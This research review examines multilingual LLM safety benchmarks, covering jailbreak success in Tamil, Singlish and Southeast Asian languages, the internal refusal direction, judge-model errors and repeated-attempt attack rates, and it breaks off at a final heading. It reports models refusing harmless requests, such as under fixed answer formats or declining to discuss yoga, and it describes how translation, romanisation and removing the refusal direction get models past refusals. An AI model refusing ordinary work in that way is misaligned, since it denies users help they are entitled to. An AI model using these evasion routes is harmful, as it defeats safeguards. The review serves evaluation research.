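Tamil is an official language of Singapore, but most of the safety research on it comes from South Asia. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in Tamil and 11 other South Asian languages, using a benchmark of 45,216 prompts. Most prompts required the model to answer in a fixed, machine-readable format and state whether it was refusing, complying or abstaining, while the rest let it answer freely.

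The fixed format made models refuse far more harmless requests. In Tamil, models refused an average of 51% of ordinary harmless requests with the format and 2% without it. Across the 12 languages, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless requests with the format and none without it. The free-text test was small, with only ten such requests per language, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that has to choose from a list containing "refuse" seems to refuse much more readily. Tests that require such a format can therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be in an ordinary chat.

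*IndicJR* also reports "jailbreak success" close to 100% for every model in free text, but the underlying tasks were harmless. The researchers surrounded Wikipedia passages with instructions typical of jailbreaks, then counted a success whenever the model didn't refuse. The figure therefore shows that such instructions rarely trigger a refusal by themselves, not that models gave harmful answers. The free-text test had only 60 openly harmful prompts, five in each language, and models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of them.

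The same definition affects the results for Latin letters, which come only from the fixed-format test. "Success" in Tamil fell from 68% in Tamil script to 45% in Latin letters, and to 58% when lines in the two scripts alternated. The average across all 12 languages fell from 76% to 42% in Latin letters. The paper treats this as a reduction in jailbreaks, but the tasks were harmless, so the drop could equally mean that models became less helpful. Answers that broke the required format counted as abstentions, so confused models would also have lowered the rate.

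*Minionese* seems to find the opposite. Its success rate on Llama rose from 15% for requests translated into Hindi to 99% when the Hindi was written in Latin letters, while the *IndicJR* average for Hindi fell from 75% to 39%. Both results could occur because models understand romanised Hindi less well, since a confused answer tends to count as a success in *Minionese* and as a failure in *IndicJR*. Neither benchmark shows how often a romanised request gets a harmful answer that someone could use in an ordinary chat.

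Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the fall in jailbreak success in *IndicJR* largely to tokenisation, but their analysis gives this only weak support. The change in success had a correlation of only about 0.09 with the number of tokens per character, compared with about 0.31 with the share of Latin letters. Script therefore seems to matter in some way that token counts don't capture.

*IndicSafe*, their other benchmark, covers Tamil only in its own script. Native speakers translated 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health into each language. Several models gave safe answers more often in Tamil than in Odia or Kannada. But Qwen 1.5 gave unclear answers to 35% of the Tamil prompts and was among the models that refused an unusually large share of harmless ones. The judge model was instructed to label factually incorrect answers as unsafe, so some of the unsafe answers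 may be ordinary mistakes.

The benchmark's low agreement figure of 12.8% comes from a strict measure, which requires the same label, out of four, in all 12 languages. On a looser measure in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's results, individual models were 58% to 85% consistent.

### Singlish and the mixtures nobody has tested

Singlish is the only everyday Southeast Asian language mixture with substantial results in these studies. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*. In one task, they gave the model a hateful statement and asked for an engaging tweet with the same meaning. The table shows how often four general-purpose models wrote a hateful tweet.

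| Model | English | Singlish | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5% | 32.2% | 15.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36.3% | 9.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 57.1% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 54.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Three of the four models did worse in Singlish than in Malay, although most Singlish words are English. An unfamiliar script can't explain this, and poor comprehension probably explains little of it. The models may have learned to recognise hateful requests mainly in standard English. Part of the gap may also come from local content, because the statements differed. The dataset draws on an English hate speech test and a separate Singaporean one that includes local slurs and expressions.

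The gap also depended on the task. When the models only had to reply to a hateful remark, each of these four gave hateful replies in Singlish at most 2.5% of the time. Adding two examples of hateful tweets to the prompt raised Llama's rate in Singlish from 54% to 77% but cut GPT-4o mini's from 32% to 0.4%. Hu and colleagues' figures show that Singlish can expose a serious weakness, but they vary too much to give a typical failure rate for Singlish conversations. Developers have since built filters specifically for Singapore's languages, including Singlish.

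None of these studies covers Taglish, Malay-English, Vietnamese without diacritics, Javanese mixed with Indonesian, or Thai, Burmese, Khmer or Lao in Latin letters. Yoo and colleagues mixed pairs of regional languages, such as Thai and Vietnamese, but reported only an average over all pairs. *Minionese* includes Indonesian and Javanese mixed with English, but it generated these prompts by machine. For Tamil in Latin letters, *IndicJR* used standardised automatic transliteration, which lacks the varied spellings people use.

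Adding languages to a benchmark doesn't test mixed-language prompts or prompts in another script if every prompt is a clean translation. *SEALGuard* (2025) introduced a test set with 29,604 prompts in each of ten languages, nine of them Southeast Asian, but used Google Translate to translate every prompt in full. Bengali is better covered because *BanglaShield* (2026) provides a safety benchmark with prompts in Bengali script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages.

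Taglish and Malay-English contain a lot of English, so models may well understand them better than pure Tagalog or Malay. That could make refusals more reliable, but the Singlish results are a good reason not to assume it. Yoo and colleagues list existing collections of natural text that mix English with Vietnamese, Tamil and Indonesian, which researchers could use to build better tests.

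## Why does refusal training carry over incompletely?

Refusal training carries over incompletely mainly because a model's internal signal that a request is harmful is weaker in languages with little training data. Often the signal is present but too weak to trigger a refusal. In the languages with the least data, it may be almost absent.

Researchers have considered three causes: too little pretraining text in the language for the model to understand the request, too little refusal data in the language, and a failure to refuse even when the model understands that the request is harmful. These causes are hard to distinguish from the model's responses, because it complies in each case, but they need different fixes. More refusal examples in Khmer won't help much if the model can't understand Khmer, and more Khmer text may be unnecessary if it can.

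### Too little refusal data, or too little text?

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in training. They first gave GPT-4 AdvBench prompts translated into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, and sorted its answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. In the high-resource languages, nearly every answer was relevant, and at most 2% of the relevant answers were harmful.

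In Javanese, the only Southeast Asian language in the set, GPT-4 refused about 52% of the prompts, gave harmful answers to about 27% (34% of the relevant responses) and gave irrelevant answers to 21%. The irrelevant answers suggest poor comprehension, but this can't fully explain the harmful ones, because GPT-4 had to understand a request at least roughly to help with it.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 2 7B, on safety data translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. None of the low-resource languages was Southeast Asian. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

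| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

Before safety training, Llama 2 was almost equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages. The gap opened because safety training helped much more in high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues balanced their data across languages, so a shortage of refusal examples can't explain the gap in the versions they trained. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help much, even in that language.

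The reward model's poor accuracy in low-resource languages explains the reinforcement learning results. This model scores answers so that the chat model can learn to produce better ones. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Llama 2 was therefore getting almost random feedback in languages such as Hausa and Igbo.

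Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the bottleneck, but their direct test offers only weak support. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. Each language had the same number of safety examples, but these were machine-translated, and the translations were probably worst in the low-resource languages.

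### What the refusal direction is

Researchers have to look inside the model to separate understanding a harmful prompt from refusing it. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list layer by layer. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the activations for harmful prompts are consistently on one side of those for harmless prompts, the line from the harmless group to the harmful group is a direction in that space.

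Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated such a direction from English prompts. They recorded a model's activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts)

They did this at several points in the model and kept the version of r that had the most effect on refusal. In 13 open chat models, adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing r made the models comply with harmful requests. The direction r therefore helps cause refusals.

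The projection of an activation onto r measures how far the activation extends in that direction. For an activation a, it is:

score = (a · r) ÷ (length of r)

Here a · r means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers. If harmful English prompts average (5, 4) and harmless ones average (1, 1), then r is (4, 3), which has length 5. The score of the average harmful prompt is (5 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 5, or 6.4. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score is above 4. The table adds two invented languages.

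| Average prompt | Activation | Score | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 4) | 6.4 | Yes |
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | No |
| Language A, harmful | (3, 2) | 3.6 | No |
| Language A, harmless | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | No |
| Language B, harmful | (−0.5, 3) | 1.4 | No |
| Language B, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | No |

In language A, harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in the same direction as in English, but only half as much. The two groups are still distinguishable, but the harmful prompts don't reach the threshold. In language B, the two groups differ at right angles to r, so the difference doesn't affect the score. There could also be a language C in which harmful and harmless prompts have the same activations, so the model can't distinguish them.

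Adding r raises every score by 5. The model would then refuse harmful prompts in both languages, but it would refuse harmless ones too.

Describing refusal with a single direction and a sharp threshold is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that one direction accounts for all refusals. *Minionese* fitted up to five directions to English refusals but found that only the main one carried over well to other languages, so one direction is a reasonable approximation for comparing languages.

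### The same direction, but a weaker signal

The finding that this direction works in almost every language seems to conflict with the finding that prompts in low-resource languages fail to activate it.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages, including Thai, to make a dataset called PolyRefuse. Removing the refusal direction calculated from English prompts made models comply with most harmful prompts in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in most languages. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, adding the English direction reduced Gemma 2's compliance only from 58% to 28%.

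*Minionese* found that the main English refusal direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in other languages, but by a smaller margin. The average separation was about 55% of the English one in Qwen, 62% in Aya and 27% in Llama. The paper concludes that the refusal mechanism is intact in low-resource languages, but that harmful prompts often project too weakly onto the refusal direction to trigger it.

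These findings are compatible. Adding or removing a direction changes the score artificially, so it tests whether the model's refusals depend on that score, but not whether an ordinary prompt scores high enough to be refused. In language A, changing the score would affect refusals just as it does in English, yet the model would still comply with the average harmful prompt.

Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups in the other languages they measured than in English. In Thai, the separation was about half as clear as in English for Llama and Qwen, and nearly as clear for Gemma, which also had the smallest safety gap in Thai. But separation isn't a reliable predictor of how often a model complies with harmful prompts. Llama and Qwen separated the groups more clearly in Yoruba than in Thai, yet complied far more often in Yoruba.

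*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for Southeast Asia. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages, including Burmese and Khmer, and tests three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The table gives refusal rates for harmful prompts in five of the languages.

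| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Thai | 81.5% | 92.8% | 71.3% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |

The researchers calculated a direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, even where models usually complied with harmful prompts. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, as in language A.

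Adding the direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. In another test, the direction was added only when a small classifier flagged a prompt as harmful. Gemma then complied with fewer than 1% of the flagged harmful prompts in low-resource languages, so a weak signal can explain nearly all of its failures on those prompts. Qwen and Llama still complied with a substantial share of the flagged prompts, so they must have another problem as well.

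Refusal training may carry over incompletely because recognising harm and refusing are partly separate processes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the internal signals for harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and found them almost at right angles. *HARC* (2026) found that the two signals diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A model could therefore recognise that a Burmese request is harmful without passing much of that information to the computation that produces refusals.

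The refusal rates also suggest that safety training in a language can matter once a model handles the language reasonably well. Llama refused more often in Thai than in Japanese, although Japanese has a larger share of Common Crawl. Meta officially supports Thai but not Japanese in Llama 3.1, so it may well have done more safety training in Thai. This doesn't contradict the Llama 2 results, because Llama 2 had little ability in its low-resource languages.

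### Does the model really recognise the harm?

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday tasks that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a model could separate the two by topic or vocabulary rather than by harmfulness. A harmless prompt like "How do I kill a process on my computer?" is a better test because it shares the word "kill" with violent requests.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) repeated this kind of test with both easy and look-alike prompts. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. With easy prompts, the AUC on Qwen2.5 7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With look-alikes, it stayed at 0.981 in Vietnamese but fell to 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and, close to chance, 0.561 in Amharic. Results for Aya Expanse were similar.

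Poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason, since the Vietnamese and Telugu prompts kept their meaning about equally well when translated back into English. Tokenisation may be part of the reason. Qwen uses more than eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for token counts. But nine languages are too few to separate these causes, and Hindi did well despite using many tokens.

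The paper describes both halves of its look-alike set as safe requests, presumably by mistake, since the comparison makes sense only if one half is harmful. If one half is harmful, the results seriously challenge the claim by Aziz and colleagues that low-resource failures are not failures of representation. Their high AUC shows that models distinguish blatantly harmful prompts from everyday tasks in Burmese and Khmer, but not that models recognize harm in those languages as well as they do in English. For Vietnamese, both kinds of test suggest that models recognize harm well.

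*Minionese* falls between the two approaches. Its harmless prompts copy the structure of the harmful ones but replace the harmful phrase, for example by asking for a letter that encourages peace instead of one that incites violence. In the tier that includes Indonesian, a classifier separated the pairs well (an AUC of at least 0.85) even where models often complied. This supports the idea that models can detect harmful requests without refusing them.

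In the lowest tier, which includes Javanese, the prompts hardly separated along the main refusal direction. The paper's phrase "intact but untriggered" is accurate there too, but here the reason is that the harm signal itself has largely collapsed. Guaraní, Yoruba and Zulu had the worst results in that tier, so Javanese may be better than the tier as a whole.

### When the directions themselves differ

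The most pessimistic results come from an August 2026 study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful prompts and then write versions adapted to local culture. They calculated the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English refusal direction it retained:

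retained share = (r in the language · r in English) ÷ (r in English · r in English)

With the translated prompts, the language retained less than 10% of the English direction in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The share was negative in half of the combinations, which means that harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results.

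A negative share is hard to reconcile with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who could still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Amharic and Swahili. The studies used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues based their direction on English alone and took their main figures from a single layer. A measurement at one layer can miss a signal that appears at another. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that in a larger Qwen model, the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, was at right angles to the English one at the layer where the English signal was strongest, but the two were more closely aligned several layers later.

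Oppong and colleagues argue that models understand the harmful meaning but don't connect it to refusal. Their main evidence is that translated prompts and culturally adapted prompts differed from harmless prompts in almost the same direction. However, they compared both sets with the same harmless prompts, so a shared difference in topic or style could produce this result. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that models split Amharic into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted. In one answer, Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, which fits their explanation well.

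Ivanova's experiments also limit the claim that the refusal direction is universal. The Qwen model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English direction reduced these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. So the English direction can influence refusals in a language the model handles poorly, but prompts in that language may not produce a usable direction. Ivanova tested only one model and had no native speakers to check the translations.

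These studies suggest that the main cause depends on how much text a language has. In Thai, Vietnamese and probably Indonesian, models seem to recognise most openly harmful requests, so the main shortage is probably in safety training. Burmese and Khmer prompts carry a detectable but weaker signal, and nobody has shown how well it holds up against look-alike prompts. Lao has even less text, so models may well fail to understand many requests, but none of these studies tested it.

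### Ideas may carry over better than things

Even within one language, refusal training may carry over better for some kinds of harm than for others. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that models generally match words across languages better for abstract concepts than for physical ones. A model might therefore link a Khmer word for "violence" to its English equivalent more reliably than it links the name of a particular tool or poisonous plant. If so, it could miss the danger in a request that names a specific object but never mentions harm.

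The study didn't test harmful requests, so this is only a plausible extension of its results. The abstract words were also much more common than the physical ones, which alone might explain why models matched them better. Larger models generally aligned concepts better than smaller ones from the same family, and most of the comparisons between languages in this section used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These comparisons may therefore overstate how badly the largest models recognise harm in Burmese or Khmer.

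## How much of the measured gap is real?

In small open models, the gap between English and languages with little data is real, because it is often too large for testing errors to explain. In commercial chat models, the gap is smaller and less consistent, and some of these models fail more often in English. A difference of a few points between Thai and English could come from bad translation or scoring errors by the judge model as easily as from the model being tested.

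When a model gives an unsafe answer to a Javanese prompt, it may be poorly protected in every language, or only in Javanese. The prompt may be difficult in any language, or it may have lost its meaning in translation. An attack success rate does not separate these causes. Zhang and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to do so.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

The researchers used MultiJail's 315 prompts in English and nine other languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese. They tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly smaller and cheaper versions. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and ran every prompt ten times in each. A judge model, GPT-5.2, graded the 1.9 million answers.

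Their analysis borrows item response theory from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the configuration is the pupil, the prompt is the question and a safe answer is a correct one. The probability that configuration j answers prompt i safely in language L is:

P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub> × [(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)])

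The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as x increases. The table explains each parameter and gives invented values for one prompt.

| Symbol | What it describes | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| δ | How much safer this configuration is in this language (negative if less safe) | 0 | −0.3 |
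| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | How much harder the language is for all models | 0 | 0.2 |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond everything else | 0 | 1.0 |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |

In English, the calculation is 2 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 3, which gives a 95% chance of a safe answer. In Thai, it is 2 × (1.7 − 1.7) = 0, or 50%. If τ were zero, the Thai result would be 2 × (1.7 − 0.7) = 2, or 88%. So of the 45-point drop, about 7 points come from the model and the language, and 38 come from something peculiar to this prompt in Thai. Someone comparing only attack success rates would attribute the whole drop to Thai.

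Separating γ from τ is difficult. If every Thai prompt were harder by the same amount, the data couldn't show whether the language (γ) or the individual prompts (τ) were responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and kept their τ close to zero.

The researchers acknowledge that this selection method is imperfect. They tested it on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had a gap. When half the prompts had realistic gaps, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When half had gaps that all ran in the same direction, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. The split between language and prompt is therefore an estimate, but the raw failure rates don't depend on that split.

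### Models that fail more often in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest failure rate of all ten languages. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, but counting only one per model gave a similar proportion (6 of 16).

The result comes mainly from Grok, whose models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference was largest for the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was about 3%, so its reversal of the expected pattern probably matters little in practice. The GPT models often followed that pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

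The researchers repeated the test on XSafety and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. These included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. The reversal therefore occurs outside MultiJail too, but which models show it seems to depend on the prompts.

Grok might have seemed safer in Javanese because it didn't understand the questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using another model to look for answers that showed Grok had misunderstood the question. These made up about 4% of its answers in Javanese and 2% or less in Swahili and Bengali. Excluding them raised the Javanese failure rate only to 16.1%, still 6 points below the English rate. However, they counted every refusal as genuine, so the check would have missed any case where a model recognised one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest.

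Nobody has yet explained the reversal. Translating the prompts from English may make them less effective, but that wouldn't explain why the GPT and Claude models mostly became less safe when given the same translations. Perhaps Grok's non-reasoning versions refuse so little in English that they have little refusal training to lose in other languages. That wouldn't explain DeepSeek, which rarely fails in any language.

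Small open models show the more familiar pattern on the same prompts. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them before trying to make them safer, and also tested OpenAI's o1-mini. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
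|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.9% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| o1-mini | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |

All four were least safe in the languages with the least data, but the difference for o1-mini was only 1.5 points.

### What is wrong with MultiJail

The gap was also uneven across prompts in the item response analysis. Of the non-anchor prompts, 44% were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, including Thai and Vietnamese, the share was between 17% and 27%. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so most of it is specific to individual prompts.

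Poor translation appears to explain little of the variation. Automatic measures of translation quality accounted for only about 1% of it, and native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali had almost no correlation with τ.

A few bad translations mattered much more. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire" a car became a question about heating one. The judge marked 57% of the models' answers to it unsafe, and the prompt had one of the largest gaps in the study. It was also an outlier in most of the other languages.

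This one prompt also affects the finding that gaps are largest for physical harms such as theft. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average τ of any category, at about 4.0, but at least eight of its 18 entries are versions of the hot-wiring prompt. Without them, the average falls to about 2, slightly below discrimination at 2.2. Weapons still average 2.7, so the pattern weakens but doesn't disappear.

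The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In total, 11% had problems, although the translations supposedly came from native speakers. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing that request would count as safe, although it would only be unhelpful.

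Some well-translated prompts may also mean less to speakers of another language. The native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts that had very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked for an American's Social Security number, which has no equivalent in some countries. Because the sample is small, Zhang and colleagues treat these mismatches only as a plausible cause.

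### When the judge creates the gap

A judge model can create a gap by itself if it makes more mistakes in one language than in another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for comparing two systems that works equally well for two languages:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

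Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Burmese. In English, the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 10.8%. In Burmese, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 15%, so the measured rate is 21.5%. The measured gap is almost 11 points, even though there is no real gap. Most of the error comes from wrongly flagged answers, because most answers are harmless.

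A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce a false gap between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is right 80% of the time about each of two equally unsafe systems, yet one scores 46% and the other 60%.

Published checks mostly find high agreement between AI judges and people. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, GPT-5 agreed with people about 93% of the time across ten languages. In the item response study, GPT-5.2 agreed with the two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time. But if 95% of answers are safe, a judge that always answers "safe" will be right 95% of the time. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can greatly overstate consistency.

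Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.96 in English, 0.88 in Vietnamese, 0.80 in Thai and 0.74 in Javanese. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for Vietnamese and Javanese. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had bilingual readers check 5% of GPT-4o's verdicts in South Asian languages and found a kappa of about 0.64.

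The choice of judge model can affect the measured failure rate as much as the language does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-4o mini's measured failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. That 3.1-point increase is twice the gap between o1-mini's best and worst language groups. Three judge models also disagreed more often about Javanese answers (16%) than about English ones (9.5%).

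Some of this disagreement may come from answers that are hard to grade, since people disagree too. When Atil and colleagues asked native speakers to grade answers, the graders' agreement on a similar scale was 0.86 in English but 0.70 in Bengali. The researchers also found that GPT-4o graded more accurately when it read answers in the original language instead of an English translation.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared LLM judges in Arabic, French, Japanese and Korean. The best judge in one language was not always the best in another, and a model's multilingual knowledge did not predict how well it judged safety.

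Judges may also respond to the wrong features of an answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models on pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic version as safer almost every time. In a more realistic test, where judges compared different models' answers, adding an apology moved the result by up to 15 points. Combining several judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If a chatbot apologises more often in English than in Khmer, such a judge could find a safety gap between answers with the same content.

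Few researchers take that precaution. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models for several languages or low-resource ones. Most relied on a single judge, and only one combined the verdicts of several.

### Answers that are unsafe but useless

Even when a judge is right that a model didn't refuse, the answer may not help an attacker. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce GPT-4's reported 43% compliance rate in Scots Gaelic and found that its answers were "generally vacuous or incoherent". The original paper had printed the beginning of an answer about explosives that seemed alarming, but Souly and colleagues found no actionable information in the full responses.

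They proposed a score that takes usefulness into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

The "refused" rating is either 0 or 1, and the other two range from 0 to 1. A vague answer rated 0.25 for both qualities scores 0.25, but a test that counts every non-refusal as a success would score it as 1. Judging answers by whether they contained typical refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on this scale, compared with human ratings. The success rates in *Minionese* also count non-refusals, so they probably overstate usable help too.

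In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured the loss of quality more directly. They made models refuse mathematics questions, used jailbreaks to get round the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct. The "tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. On the hardest questions, a large Llama 3.1 model normally got 44.5% right. Translation into other languages cut that accuracy by more than 40%, to less than 27%. A scam message requires less precision than competition mathematics, so the loss may be smaller for many real requests.

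Garbled answers are another problem because judges have to decide whether to call them unsafe or invalid. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same 3,150 Llama answers, and GPT-4o marked more of them invalid and fewer unsafe. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* avoids the problem by measuring which of several fixed answers a model assigns the highest probability. This separates the model's preference from its ability to write but doesn't show what a user would receive.

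A model's poor ability in a low-resource language can also make it look safer in that language than it is. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested a small Llama 3.1 model in English, Tagalog and four other languages. One group of prompts consisted of requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. The model reproduced English lyrics but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. This made English look less safe, so Gaikwad rightly left these prompts out.

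On the remaining 75 prompts, the model gave no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog (6.7%) and an average of seven across the five other languages (9.3%). This is one of the few results for Tagalog, but the sample is too small to establish the size of the gap. The model had no failures on the 50 standard English prompts, but its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 7%. No native speaker checked the judge's verdicts.

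### Comparing rates from different tests

The fall from 79% in 2023 to 9.3% is almost no evidence of progress, because the older figure counts the best of four attempts and the models and prompts were different. Gaikwad, who compares the two figures, suggests that safety training may explain the fall.

The number of attempts can matter more than the method of attack. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreak had 392 attempts per prompt and an 89% success rate, while the other had one attempt per prompt and a 31% success rate. In their own test, they sent harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each without any jailbreak, using settings that made its output very random. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the prompts.

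Zhang and colleagues found that answers in low-resource languages vary more from one run to the next, so repeated attempts could exaggerate language gaps. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts in each of two languages. In the first, it always fails on the same prompts, while in the second, every prompt has a 10% chance of failure on each attempt. After ten attempts per prompt, 10% of prompts will have failed at least once in the first language, compared with about 65% in the second. This difference matters if an attacker can keep trying, but the risk from a single attempt is the same in both languages.

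The choice of prompts can also distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak test. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Souly and colleagues report that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a model's handling of that one subject counts 24 times.

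### Which claims survive

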